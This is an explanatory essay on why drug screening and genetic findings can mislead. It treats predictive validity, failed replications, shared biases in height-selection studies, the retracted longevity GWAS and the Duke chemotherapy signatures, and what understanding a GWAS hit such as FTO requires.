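At a predictive validity of 0.2, testing a hundred times as many candidates raises the share from 4.6% to 7.2%. Increasing validity by 0.1 raises the share to 8.5% without testing any more candidates. At 0.4, a gain of 0.1 still raises the share slightly more than a tenfold increase in throughput does, and at 0.5 the two have about the same effect. Scannell and Bosley likewise found that, over much of the range they explored, a gain of 0.1 offset a tenfold and sometimes a hundredfold change in throughput. They suggest that many people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as experimental noise.

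Adding tests of the same quality helps much less than using a better test. In an example where one candidate in ten is good, a company using a single test with a predictive validity of 0.9 has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With three successive tests that each have a validity of 0.6, it has to screen 70, and the candidates it selects are still less likely to be good. A second test can lower the share of good candidates among those selected if it agrees closely with the first test but poorly with results in patients.

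A candidate can score highly because it is good or because the proxy is flawed, and a wider search finds more extreme cases of both. With a predictive validity of 0.5, the top 1 in 1,000 candidates by score average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in score but only 1.7 in true performance. For the top 1 in 100,000, the averages are 4.5 and 2.2. The wider search selects better candidates, but their true performance improves only half as much as their scores, and the gap between the two widens from 1.7 to 2.2 standard deviations.

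The outcome is worse when a flaw can produce higher scores than any real effect. Suppose that one compound in 20,000 interferes with the assay so strongly that it outscores every real inhibitor. A library of 1,000 compounds has about a 5% chance of containing one, so its top scorer is probably something else. A library of a million contains about 50, and all of them rank above the best real inhibitor.

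This resembles the winner's curse in genome-wide studies, but repeating the test does not correct it, because a compound that interferes with an assay gets the same inflated score every time. Similarly, a training method that exploits a flaw in an honesty test would keep passing that test.

Scannell and Bosley hypothesise that poor proxies caused the historical decline, but the model does not show this. The hypothesis would be hard to test, because nobody can give a large number of candidates to patients to see how well each proxy predicted the results. The comparison also leaves out the cost of each improvement. A company knows roughly what it costs to screen ten times as many compounds, but may have no idea how to raise the predictive validity of an Alzheimer's model by 0.1. Scannell and Bosley think this is partly why managers favour throughput, which is easy to measure and report.

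### The published findings behind the targets

A screen can work perfectly and still target the wrong protein. Companies often choose targets from published academic research, and many try to repeat the key experiments before spending money on a screen. Two of these companies reported the results of their attempts.

At Bayer, 23 laboratory heads answered a questionnaire about 67 projects from the previous four years, most of them on cancer. The company's results fully matched the published ones in only about 20–25% of the projects. In almost two-thirds, inconsistencies delayed the work considerably or, more often, ended it. Bayer was no more likely to reproduce a finding reported by several independent groups than a finding reported by one.

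The results at Amgen, an American biotechnology company, were even worse. *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012) reported that Amgen scientists tried to confirm 53 "landmark" papers over ten years and succeeded with six, or 11%. When an attempt failed, they tried to contact the original researchers, exchange materials with them and repeat the experiment under their direction, occasionally in the original laboratory. In the studies they confirmed, the researchers had paid close attention to controls and to their own possible bias. In the others, the people analysing the results often knew which samples had received the treatment, and the papers sometimes presented experiments that did not reflect the full data.

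The 11% is not a replication rate for cancer research in general, because Amgen chose papers that reported something completely new, which are more likely to be wrong. It also counted a finding as "non-reproduced" if it was not robust enough to drive a drug programme, a higher standard than getting the same result again. Scientists had nonetheless built on many of the failed papers, some of which had led to clinical trials. Among papers in the most prominent journals, the failed ones had an average of 248 citations and the confirmed ones 231.

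Neither company said which studies had failed, and both disclosed very little about their methods, so nobody outside the companies could check whether the original work or the replication was at fault. Commercial secrecy was part of the reason, but the original investigators had also often required Amgen to sign confidentiality agreements, according to Begley's 2014 slides, *How to Identify the Papers Where the Data Just Won't Stand Up*. Amgen later published data on three failed replications, but none was of a cancer study (BioSpace, *Amgen Releases Secret Data on Three Failed Studies*).

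A public project has since provided better evidence. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers, after outside reviewers had approved the plans. For originally positive results, the median effect was 85% smaller the second time. Of the 112 effects that they could judge by several criteria, 46% replicated, which is much better than Amgen's 11%. But only 43% of the positive results were statistically significant again, and the experiments had enough statistical power that about 87% should have been if the original findings were accurate.

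The project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that none of the 193 was described in enough detail to repeat without asking the original researchers, who were unhelpful or did not reply in 32% of cases. The project excluded papers that consisted only of genomics or high-throughput assays, so its results mostly concern hypothesis-led research, which supplied many of the targets for data-driven screens.

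All these projects looked for false positives. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, point out that nobody knows how often laboratory research wrongly rejects a treatment that would have worked. Companies rarely find out, because they do not test rejected compounds in patients.

### Two screens of the same cancer cells

Screening data can also be unreliable in itself, apart from whether it predicts results in patients. In 2012, two large projects, the Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer and the Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia, published the effects of many drugs on hundreds of cancer cell lines, which are populations of tumour cells that laboratories keep growing. Both projects aimed to find genetic features that predict which tumours a drug will kill. Fifteen drugs appeared in both, so outsiders could compare the results.

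Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues compared two projects' datasets in 2013 and concluded that the measurements of drug response were inconsistent. The two projects replied jointly in 2015 that 67% of the compounds they could evaluate showed reasonable agreement, and that both datasets led to similar genetic predictors.

*Assessment of pharmacogenomic agreement* (Safikhani, El-Hachem and colleagues, 2016), a rebuttal from Haibe-Kains's group, disputed how the projects had reached that figure. The projects had used several measures of agreement and counted a drug if it passed on any of them. With enough measures, every drug would eventually pass. On the most common measure, the dose needed for half the maximum effect, 8 of the 15 drugs had a correlation above 0.5, but only one reached 0.8, the guideline for good agreement between laboratories. When comparing predictors, the projects had also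 used one project's genetic data for both sides, which hid any disagreement in the genetic measurements.

Some of the low correlations may overstate how much the screens disagreed. If a drug leaves nearly all cell lines unharmed, the differences between those lines are mostly noise, so two screens can have a low correlation even if they agree on the few lines the drug kills. But even when the projects sorted cell lines into just two groups, sensitive and insensitive, agreement was at least moderate for only 6 of the 15 drugs.

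Different protocols don't fully explain the disagreement either. One of the projects had tested two drugs at both its British and American sites using the same protocol, and the correlations between the sites were 0.57 and 0.39. Such low repeatability limits predictive validity, because a measurement cannot correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its correlation with its own repeat. For these two drugs, the limits would be about 0.75 and 0.62, even if the cells were perfect stand-ins for patients.

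### Other explanations for the decline

Regulation accounts for some of the fall in drugs per dollar. Regulators now demand more evidence than they did in 1950, which makes each drug more expensive to develop however good the screening is. Regulators also stopped doctors from experimenting on patients as freely as in the 1950s and 1960s. Researchers of that era tested few compounds and often knew little about how they worked, but they watched the effects directly in people, which is about as valid as a proxy can be. The stricter rules were ethically right, but they took away a very productive way of finding drugs.

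Another common explanation is that companies have already found the easy drugs. Scannell doubts the simple version of this, because chemists could make a practically unlimited number of compounds and many possible targets remain unused. The explanation is also circular if the only evidence for it is that companies find fewer drugs.

He prefers an explanation that starts with the success of older drugs. When a patent expires, the price often falls by about 90%, and a new drug for the same disease has to compete with a cheap one that already works. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. Companies have therefore moved towards diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where earlier research failed and the laboratory models are poor. The good models, such as those for bacterial infections and high blood pressure, led to good drugs, which left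 less need for those models. If this is right, running out of easy drugs and relying on poor models are largely the same problem, and it makes little sense to ask how much each contributed to the decline.

The decline in drugs per dollar ended around 2010. Over the next decade, that figure rose modestly and annual approvals roughly doubled, though each new drug had fewer eligible patients. Scannell attributes the recovery to work on rare diseases and cancers with a simple genetic cause, for which researchers can build models that predict results in patients fairly well. That fits the argument that predictive validity matters, but companies also had commercial reasons to develop drugs for rare diseases, so the recovery alone doesn't show that better models caused it.

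Better disease models would help more widely, but companies have little incentive to build them. A company can patent a compound, but once a trial proves that a mechanism works, competitors can pursue it without having paid for the model that revealed it. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials because of results in cell and animal models. According to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considered those models inadequate.

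Scannell expected AI to raise the industry's productivity only modestly in the near term. His figures end around 2021 and AI has advanced enormously since, so the forecast may well be too low, but his main reason still deserves attention. AI had helped most with chemistry, which was not the main bottleneck, while the biological data for poorly treated diseases came from the same weak disease models that had failed to yield drugs. An AI system trained on the results of a bad assay can become very good at predicting that assay without getting better at predicting what happens in patients.

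## Errors that passed replication

Repeating a study does not expose a mistake that every version of it makes, just as repeating a drug screen does not expose a compound that fools the assay. Suppose several studies measure the same effect. Each one's result is

result = true effect + *s* + *e*

where *e* is chance error, which differs from study to study, and *s* is a shared error, a mistake common to all of them. Averaging 100 studies makes the chance error ten times smaller but leaves *s* unchanged. Comparing the studies with each other does not help either, because subtracting one result from another cancels *s*.

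*Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis, 2009) states that consistent replication makes a genetic association much more credible but may not rule out false associations caused by "biases shared by many studies". A few years later, a bias of this kind misled much of the research on the evolution of human height.

### Natural selection and height

Northern Europeans are taller on average than southern Europeans. Diet or genes might explain this. If the cause is genetic, variants that make people taller could have become more common in the north through natural selection or by chance, which geneticists call drift.

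From 2012, a series of papers argued that selection had contributed to height differences between populations. They calculated a polygenic score for each population by multiplying the frequency of the taller version of each variant by the variant's estimated effect on height, then adding up the results. Scores rose from south to north more steeply than drift could explain. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) lists nine earlier studies of the question, all of which reported a strong signal. *Why structure matters* (Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg, 2019) reports that one analysis put the probability of getting its result by chance at 10⁻⁷⁴.

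Most of these studies took their effect estimates from GIANT, a consortium that combined 79 separate GWAS covering 253,288 people. Each GWAS used its own data to correct for ancestry, and *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, 2019) points out that small studies cannot do this well. If northerners are taller because of their diet, an imperfect correction makes any variant that is more common in the north seem to add a little height.

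The error in each variant's estimated effect was tiny, but it always made northerners seem taller. Suppose that every variant changes height by 1 mm per copy, and that the taller version is 5 percentage points more common in either the north or the south, at random. Suppose also that the bias adds 0.1 mm to the estimated effect of whichever version is more common in the north. People carry two copies, so each variant contributes 0.1 mm to the north–south difference in a random direction, plus 0.01 mm of bias towards the north. The random contributions mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of variants, while the total bias grows in proportion to that number.

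| Variants in the score | Typical difference from drift | False difference from bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| 1,700 | 4 mm | 17 mm |
| 10,000 | 10 mm | 100 mm |

With 1,700 variants, about as many as the 2019 reanalyses used, the false difference is four times the typical effect of drift. Drift alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in 20,000. Adding variants makes the problem worse. Researchers had seen the signal grow as they included weaker variants and found this encouraging.

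Comparing the estimates variant by variant would hardly reveal the bias. In the example, the biased estimates correlate at 0.995 with the true effects. In the real data, Sohail and colleagues found a genetic correlation of 0.94 between GIANT and UK Biobank, even though analyses of the two led to very different conclusions about selection.

The earlier researchers knew that ancestry could mislead them, so they checked their results with siblings. Full siblings have the same ancestors, so ancestry cannot explain why one is taller than the other. The first check, in 2012, compared the effects of 1,400 variants in GIANT with their effects among 4,819 people from families in one American study, and the two sets of effects were consistent. But a slight bias would barely affect this kind of agreement. A later check used about 17,500 pairs of siblings and showed the north–south pattern without relying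 on GIANT to choose the variants.

That was weaker evidence than it should have been, because the sibling estimates that the team released in 2016, which other researchers went on to use, came from software with a bug that let the effects of ancestry back in. The bug had nothing to do with GIANT's weak correction, but both let in the same differences between northern and southern Europe, so two unrelated mistakes produced the same false pattern.

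Berg et al. and Sohail et al. independently repeated the analysis with about 337,000 UK Biobank participants of British ancestry, and the evidence of selection shrank sharply or disappeared. In one test, Sohail et al. measured how much scores differ among 19 European populations, using a statistic that would be about 18 under drift alone. It was 1,100 with GIANT's estimates and 64 with UK Biobank's. With estimates from UK Biobank siblings, this test no longer gave evidence of selection.

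Two checks by Berg and colleagues suggested that the error was in GIANT rather than UK Biobank. First, versions more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have larger effects on height in GIANT than in UK Biobank, as one would expect if GIANT had not fully corrected for ancestry. Second, they reran the UK Biobank analysis with no ancestry correction, in case the correction had removed a real signal, and the signal still did not appear. In the sibling data, the evolutionarily older version seemed to make people taller for 1,201 of 1,642 variants, when about half would be expected. The sibling team confirmed the bug in November 2018, and in its corrected data the count was 851 of 1,699.

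Finding the error took about seven years, and both teams that found it included researchers who had worked on the earlier studies. The main change was that they now had UK Biobank, a large and fairly uniform sample with genetic data for each participant. GIANT had given them only summary estimates.

Most of the links GIANT found between variants and height are real, and there may also have been some selection. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* reports that sibling data show a signal of selection for height over the past 2,000 years, about half as strong as the signal in ordinary GWAS data. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* attributes the north–south difference to ancestry from the Eurasian steppe rather than to selection.

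Similar errors have affected other claims about selection. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 38 places in the genome where earlier studies had reported selection. Twenty did not hold up, mostly because those studies seem not to have fully accounted for the mixing of populations.

### The longevity study

The 2010 genome-wide association study of long life included a replication, but its authors retracted the study because of differences between genotyping chips. It had compared 1,055 centenarians with 1,267 other people and reported that 150 variants could identify the centenarians with 77% accuracy. One of the chips misread some variants. According to the Associated Press (2010), the team had used that chip for 7% of the main set and 17% of the replication set.

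Using a faulty chip for a small share of the centenarians is enough to create a convincing false result. Suppose 5% of people carry a variant, but one chip reports it in everyone tested. If that chip were used for a tenth of the centenarians and none of the controls, the study would find the variant in 14.5% of centenarians and 5% of controls. With the study's sample sizes, this difference would easily pass the genome-wide significance threshold.

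The replication used new centenarians but kept the source of the bias. 23andMe's *Uncertainty Surrounds Longevity GWAS* (2010) explains that both rounds drew controls from the same reference dataset and used the same genotyping method for the centenarians. The journal's reviewers also let the paper through without a check of the variants on a different technology, though Genetic Future's *Serious flaws revealed in "longevity genes" study* (2010) calls such a check standard practice. The lead authors told ScienceInsider, in *Authors of Controversial Longevity Study Discuss the Furor* (2010), that they had not known about the chip's problems and heard of the concerns through the media.

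Specialists became suspicious within days, partly because of a graph in the supplementary material. A real association usually shows up at several neighbouring variants, but the strongest ones here each appeared at a single variant. Kári Stefánsson, who ran the genetics company deCODE, knew the chip's faults and estimated from the published figures that the team had used it for about 8% of the centenarians. The true figure was 10%.

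23andMe, which sells genetic tests, tested the prediction on its own customers, comparing 134 people aged 95 or over with more than 50,000 others. The paper had reported a score of 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. 23andMe got 0.532, which was not significantly better than guessing.

Sebastiani's group retracted the paper in July 2011 but maintained that its main findings still held, according to Retraction Watch's *Sebastiani group retracts genetics of aging study from Science* (2011). *Science* stressed that there had been no misconduct. The corrected version, *Genetic Signatures of Exceptional Longevity in Humans* (Sebastiani, Solovieff and colleagues, 2012), reported 89% accuracy in the data used to build the model but only about 60% in an independent sample. The model was better at recognising the very oldest people. Only one variant clearly reached genome-wide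 significance, and it was near APOE, a gene already linked to lifespan.

### The Duke chemotherapy signatures

In 2006, researchers at Duke University reported that they could predict which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. They compared laboratory cancer cells that a drug killed easily with cells that resisted it, and looked for genes whose activity differed. Those genes formed a "signature" for classifying patients' tumours. Doctors at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method, so the statisticians Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes tried to work out how to apply it.

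Baggerly and Coombes (2009) had to reconstruct an analysis because the original paper did not explain enough for them to repeat it. For example, they matched columns of unlabelled numbers with public data on known cell lines. In *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, they call this kind of reconstruction "forensic bioinformatics".

Most of the errors were simple. Some gene lists had slipped by one row, which replaced each gene with its neighbour in the table. For the drug doxorubicin, the Duke paper listed 23 patients as sensitive and 99 as resistant, while the study that supplied the data had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. The labels had probably been swapped, and a test with swapped labels recommends a drug to the patients it will not help. Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and some were labelled both sensitive and resistant.

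The signatures also came with a biological explanation. A 2007 paper on the drug cisplatin noted that its signature included ERCC1 and ERCC4, which help repair DNA, and that cancer cells can resist cisplatin by repairing their DNA. But Baggerly and Coombes could not get these genes from the data. Baggerly (2025), in *The Importance of Reproducibility in High-Throughput Biology*, adds that two of the four entries they could not match were not on the type of chip used for the analysis.

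The Duke team answered its critics by calling the approach "reproducible and robust" and citing two later papers in which it had worked again. But those papers used the same procedure, and Baggerly and Coombes found errors in them too.

Baggerly and Coombes first sent questions to Duke in November 2006. Starting in 2007, Duke opened three trials that used the signatures to choose patients' chemotherapy. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) lists 127 patients in the trials, while Baggerly gives 117. After Baggerly and Coombes had published their analysis and the National Cancer Institute had raised concerns, Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 and asked two outside statisticians to review the work.

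During the review, the Duke researchers posted new data, and Baggerly found incorrect sample or gene labels for all 59 validation samples. University leaders did not pass his report to the reviewers because they worried it might "bias" them. The reviewers worked from data the Duke researchers supplied and concluded that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed". Duke restarted the trials in early 2010.

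The National Cancer Institute then obtained the data and code for the cisplatin test and could not reproduce the results. In July 2010, more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists wrote to its director, according to the Institute of Medicine. Duke finally checked the original records and found that the drug-sensitivity figures it had given the National Cancer Institute were wrong. With the correct figures, the test's predictions were not associated with sensitivity. Duke ended two of the trials in November 2010, four years after the first questions, and the third in February 2011.

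Federal investigators concluded in 2015 that the case involved fraud, and Baggerly calls it "pathological", so it is weak evidence of how often honest researchers make such mistakes. It is better evidence of how easily errors can get past colleagues. Duke later surveyed 162 investigators who had worked on 40 papers with one of the lead researchers, and none had asked questions or called for a retraction until the university contacted them.

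### Altered gene names and missing data

Spreadsheet programs such as Excel turn some gene names into dates. MARCH1 and MARC1, two different genes, both become "Mar-01", so readers cannot always tell which one the researchers meant. For *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann and colleagues used a program to search 35,175 supplementary files from 18 journals. They confirmed errors in 704 papers, or 19.6% of those with gene lists in Excel files.

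The warning had little effect. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) used better software to search papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 30.9% of those with such lists, with no improvement after 2016. *Gene Updater*, which describes a tool for repairing date errors, still found them in 28 of the 81 files with gene names in a sample from June 2022.

Laboratories share this error because they use the same software. If two groups independently find that MARCH1 matters, the software may alter the name in both lists. The harm is probably small in most cases, since a few altered names in a long supplementary table rarely change a paper's main conclusion. The surveys count damaged files, so they do not show how many conclusions were wrong.

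Missing data can prevent even a basic check. *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (Ioannidis et al., 2009) examined 18 papers from *Nature Genetics* that had measured the activity of many genes at once. Two teams of analysts tried to repeat one table or figure from each paper. They reproduced two, partly reproduced six, and could not reproduce ten, mainly because the data were unavailable. These failures do not show that the results were wrong. According to Baggerly and Coombes, the journal required authors to deposit their raw data.

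### What it took to find the errors

Reviewers usually read a paper but not its files, where most of these errors were. They therefore first need the code and the original raw data. Duke's outside reviewers had plenty of material to analyse, but it came from the people whose work they were judging.

Data from a different source help if they don't share the suspected weakness. The longevity study's second sample had new people but used the same chip and the same source of controls. Data from 23andMe's customers provided a much better test. For height, the best available alternative was sibling data, but a bug had corrupted it, so that data needed checking too.

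Another useful tool is a negative control, a test that should find nothing if the method works. The longevity team could have compared two groups of ordinary people whose DNA had been analysed on different chips. Any variant that appeared to differ strongly between the groups would probably have been an artefact. But a negative control detects only the kind of error it is designed for. The 2003 study of stress and the serotonin gene passed one, but its main finding was almost certainly false.

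Finally, someone needs the time and a reason to look for errors. Baggerly and Coombes had colleagues who wanted to treat patients with the method, and 23andMe was interested in the longevity results for its customers. Duke had reasons not to look closely, including its reputation and a licence agreement with a company set up to sell the tests. The Institute of Medicine thought a thorough review would probably have taken four to six weeks of intensive work. AI agents could do that work for much less money, although agents built from the same model may miss the same errors.

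The height case shows that the investigators need not be outsiders. People who know a method well may be the best at finding its faults, if they are willing to overturn their own results. But depending on that willingness would be unwise, and the Duke researchers did not show it.

### Was data-driven research worse at catching errors?

Baggerly and Coombes argue that large datasets make simple mistakes harder to notice. A doctor may know from experience that a high level of one protein is a bad sign, and so notice if a study reports the reverse, but nobody has such an intuition about a combination of 50 genes. In studies of height, biases too small to matter in any one genetic variant became overwhelming when researchers added up thousands of them. Data-driven studies also rely on shared resources, so one flawed set of estimates can affect many papers, whereas a mislabelled test tube in a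 small laboratory usually affects only one.

Swapped labels and shifted rows can happen in any kind of research. Research on large datasets often leaves files that others can inspect, whereas a mistake in a laboratory notebook may never be found. Nobody could search 35,000 notebooks for a known error the way Ziemann and colleagues searched spreadsheets. The public project that repeated cancer experiments found the laboratory papers too vague to work from alone. It took huge genetic datasets to convincingly refute the serotonin gene's supposed role in depression.

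The first argument is probably right that data-driven research made some errors more widespread, but the second is right that it also made them easier to catch when researchers shared their data. Much of that advantage disappears when they do not, as the Duke case and the microarray papers show. A count of known errors cannot show which kind of research was more reliable, because it includes only the errors that somebody found.

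## What is understood after a search succeeds

Understanding a finding means being able to explain why it holds and predict what will happen if conditions change, while checking it shows only whether it holds.

The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory they know how to use. His test is whether they can see roughly what the theory implies for a new case without doing the full calculation. In the philosopher James Woodward's "interventionist" account, explanation depends on what would happen if someone changed the supposed cause. A falling barometer predicts storms well, but moving the needle by hand does not cause one, so the barometer does not explain the storm.

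The difference matters most when someone acts on a finding. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* (Watson, 2021) describes a model trained on hospital records that rated pneumonia patients as low risk if they also had asthma. These patients tended to survive because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Data from new patients at the same hospital would have confirmed the pattern. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would have withheld the treatment that was keeping patients with asthma alive.

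### From a region of DNA to a mechanism

Most hits from genome-wide association studies (GWAS) leave the mechanism unknown. *Translation of genome-wide association study* (Bruner and Grant, 2024) reports that over 90% of the variants found in these studies lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes. The association alone cannot show which variant in the region is the cause, which gene it acts on, or in which tissue.

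Larger samples help less than one might expect, because people inherit neighbouring variants together. Suppose a causal variant gives a signal ten standard errors from zero, and a neighbouring variant with no effect has a correlation of 0.995 with the causal one. The neighbour will show the stronger signal about 31% of the time. Quadrupling the sample only reduces that to 16%.

Geneticists have worked on one such region, in a gene called FTO, since 2007. People with two copies of the risk version have 1.7 times the odds of obesity and gain about 3 kg more fat than people with none (Bjune, Laber and colleagues, 2025, *IRX3 controls a SUMOylation-dependent differentiation switch in adipocyte precursor cells*). That is a very large effect for a common variant, and studies have found it across ages and ethnic groups.

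*The importance of considering regulatory domains in genome-wide analyses* points out that studies found no link between the variants and FTO's activity. A change in FTO itself had been the obvious explanation, because mice without the gene were lean and mice with extra copies became obese. Those experiments showed that the gene can affect weight, but they didn't show that the human variants work through it.

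In 2014 researchers found that the DNA folds so that the region touches another gene, IRX3, about half a million DNA letters away. In human brain samples, the obesity variants were associated with differences in IRX3's activity but not in FTO's, and mice without Irx3 weighed 25–30% less than normal mice. The region seemed to contain an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that makes another gene more active.

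*FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans* (Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues, 2015) then tried to establish each step from variant to body weight. The FTO region held 89 common variants, none of which altered a protein.

| Question | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which cells matter? | Compared signs of gene regulation in 127 human cell types | An unusually long enhancer in the precursors of fat cells, 2.4 times as active with the risk version |
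| Which genes does it control? | Looked for genes in contact with the region and compared their activity in people with and without the risk version | Eight candidates, of which IRX3 and a neighbour, IRX5, differed |
| Which variant is the cause? | Ranked variants by how well evolution had preserved the DNA pattern around them, then changed the top one | A single letter, at a position called rs1421085 |
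| What does the change do? | Tested which proteins attach there | A protein that normally restrains the enhancer, ARID5B, can no longer attach |
| What happens in the cell? | Compared developing fat cells from the two groups | IRX3 and IRX5 are twice as active, and the cells store more fat and burn less of it as heat |
| What happens in the body? | Blocked Irx3 in the fat of mice | Leaner mice that burned more energy without eating less |

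In the most convincing test, the team used gene editing to repair the single letter in a patient's cells, and the cells' heat production rose sevenfold. Reducing IRX3 or IRX5 had a similar effect in cells with the risk version but no significant effect in cells without it, as expected under the proposed mechanism. No GWAS could have distinguished this letter from the variant with the strongest reported signal, because people always inherit the two together.

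This explanation may be incomplete. Laber and Cox (2015), in a commentary also titled *FTO obesity variant circuitry and adipocyte browning in humans*, noted that disabling Fto in mice affects fat much as disabling Irx3 does, so FTO might still play a part. A later study, *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes*, reported the opposite effect, that IRX3 helps fat cells burn energy. It found rare protein-altering variants of IRX3 in 19 of 861 obese people and 9 of 916 lean ones, which is suggestive but only just statistically significant.

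Two groups put the human variant into mice and got conflicting results. In *Mice harboring the obesity-associated SNP rs1421085 exhibit increased body weight*, Sullivan, Flippo and colleagues kept their mice warm and fed them a high-fat diet. Those with the variant ate more and gained more weight, and Irx3 was more active in their brains. In 2023 the other group reported that its mice resisted weight gain on a high-fat diet and burned more energy in brown fat, and it attributed these effects to Fto after all. The effects were weaker in warm housing, so temperature may account for some of the disagreement, but it does not explain why one group's mice were fatter and the other's leaner.

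Part of the problem may have been that researchers were looking for a single variant acting in a single tissue. *Extensive pleiotropism and allelic heterogeneity mediate metabolic effects of IRX3 and IRX5* (2021) reports that several variants in the region alter several enhancers, which affect IRX3 and IRX5 in both fat and the brain. UChicago Medicine's *Expression of obesity-associated genes correlate with metabolic and behavioral changes* quotes Marcelo Nóbrega, one of the researchers, as saying that "everyone was right".

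That is probably too generous, because some results point in opposite directions. The link from the region to IRX3 and IRX5 now has good support. *Linking the FTO obesity rs1421085 variant circuitry* (2021), for example, reports that deleting the regulatory DNA from mice changed the activity of both genes. But a drug developer would need to know whether to raise or lower IRX3, and in which tissue. Eighteen years after the first reports, Bjune and colleagues were still working out what IRX3 does in developing fat cells. Removing it completely from mouse cells stopped them from becoming fat cells and pushed them towards bone, so less IRX3 is not always better.

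### When thousands of genes contribute

FTO is one of more than 1,100 regions that geneticists have linked to body-mass index, and most of the others have much weaker effects. Even with unlimited time and money, geneticists might not find a short explanation for each.

Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed an explanation for this in 2017, the "omnigenic" model. They started by observing that variants associated with a trait do not cluster around genes with an obvious role in it. *The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence* describes these variants as spread across a very large fraction of the genes active in the relevant tissue. The model divides these genes into "core" genes, whose products affect the trait directly, and "peripheral" genes, which affect it only by changing the activity of core genes. Nearly every active gene belongs to the same regulatory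 network, so nearly every one has a slight influence on the trait.

Peripheral genes can account for most of the inherited variation in a trait because there are so many of them. *Chargaff's second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions* gives the ratio of peripheral to core genes as 100 to 1 or more. If a trait has 50 core genes and 5,000 peripheral ones, and each core gene accounts for 40 times as much of the variation as each peripheral gene, the peripheral genes still account for 71% of it (5,000 / (5,000 + 50 × 40)).

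If this is right, many GWAS hits are real but have no short causal explanation. The full explanation of a typical hit would be that it slightly changes one gene, which slightly changes several others, and so on until the effects reach something that matters for the trait. Someone could trace that path in principle, but would learn little about the trait.

Critics have mostly attacked the idea of core genes. Naomi Wray and colleagues argued in 2018 that common diseases are more complicated than a core and a periphery, and *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction* reports a similar criticism, that the omnigenic model oversimplifies. Alternatively, a disease like diabetes may have many contributing genes because it combines several processes, such as the control of fat and of insulin, each with its own genetics. The model's proponents reply in *GWAS of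 three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* that combining processes doesn't fully explain the number of genes, because even a trait as simple as blood urate level involves a huge number of variants.

That study also found that, for urate and two hormones, many of the strongest signals were near genes that biochemists already knew to be involved. Short explanations may therefore be available for the strongest signals, even if the rest are many tiny effects. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* found peripheral genes acting together on core genes in many tissues, as the model assumes, but leaves measuring the size of the effects to later work.

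The omnigenic model provides limited understanding. A geneticist who accepts it can predict that a larger study will find more variants, with weaker effects, near genes active in the relevant tissue. The model explains why the list of variants is so long, but it doesn't explain most of the individual variants.

### Using a finding before anyone can explain it

Drug companies can benefit from genetic findings long before anyone has established the mechanism. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) examined 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease that companies had worked on since 2000. They counted a pair as genetically supported if human studies had linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar trait. The 7.3% of pairs with this support were 2.6 times as likely as the others to get from the first human trials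 to market.

If 9% of programmes without genetic support succeeded, about 23% of those with it would. Most would still fail, but few other changes in drug discovery have seemed likely to help as much. The advantage was greatest in the later trials, where a wrong target would do the most damage.

The size of a variant's effect made no detectable difference. This makes sense because a variant is a small natural experiment on a gene, and a drug can have a much larger effect. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol a great deal, although common variants near the gene for the enzyme they block change it only slightly.

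Some understanding did help, however. The success rate rose with confidence that researchers had matched the variant to the right gene. It was highest, at 3.7 times, for evidence mainly from rare diseases with a single faulty gene, where there is usually little doubt about which gene is responsible. A company that had taken the gene nearest to the strongest obesity signal would have chosen FTO. To pick a target, a company needs to know which gene matters and whether to increase or reduce its activity, but it can leave most of the other steps for later.

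The 2.6 figure compares past programmes, few of which companies had started because of genetic evidence. Among 38 marketed pairs with GWAS support and a known launch year, 18 gained that support only in or after the year of launch. This makes it less likely that companies just tried harder with genetically supported drugs. But it also means a drug's success could bias the genetic evidence, since geneticists deciding which gene explains a signal may favour one that a successful drug already targets.

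### Drugs with unknown or mistaken targets

Companies have also found good drugs without knowing the target. Ezetimibe, which lowers cholesterol, went on sale in the United States in 2002, about two years before researchers identified the protein in the gut that it acts on. Animal experiments and clinical trials had already shown that it worked.

Estimates of how common this is vary. In 2011 David Swinney and Jason Anthony traced the origins of drugs approved in the United States between 1999 and 2008. Of the 50 small-molecule drugs that worked in a new way, 28 came from phenotypic screening, in which researchers look for a useful effect on cells or animals without assuming a target. Only 17 came from programmes built around a target, even though the industry had concentrated on targets for years.

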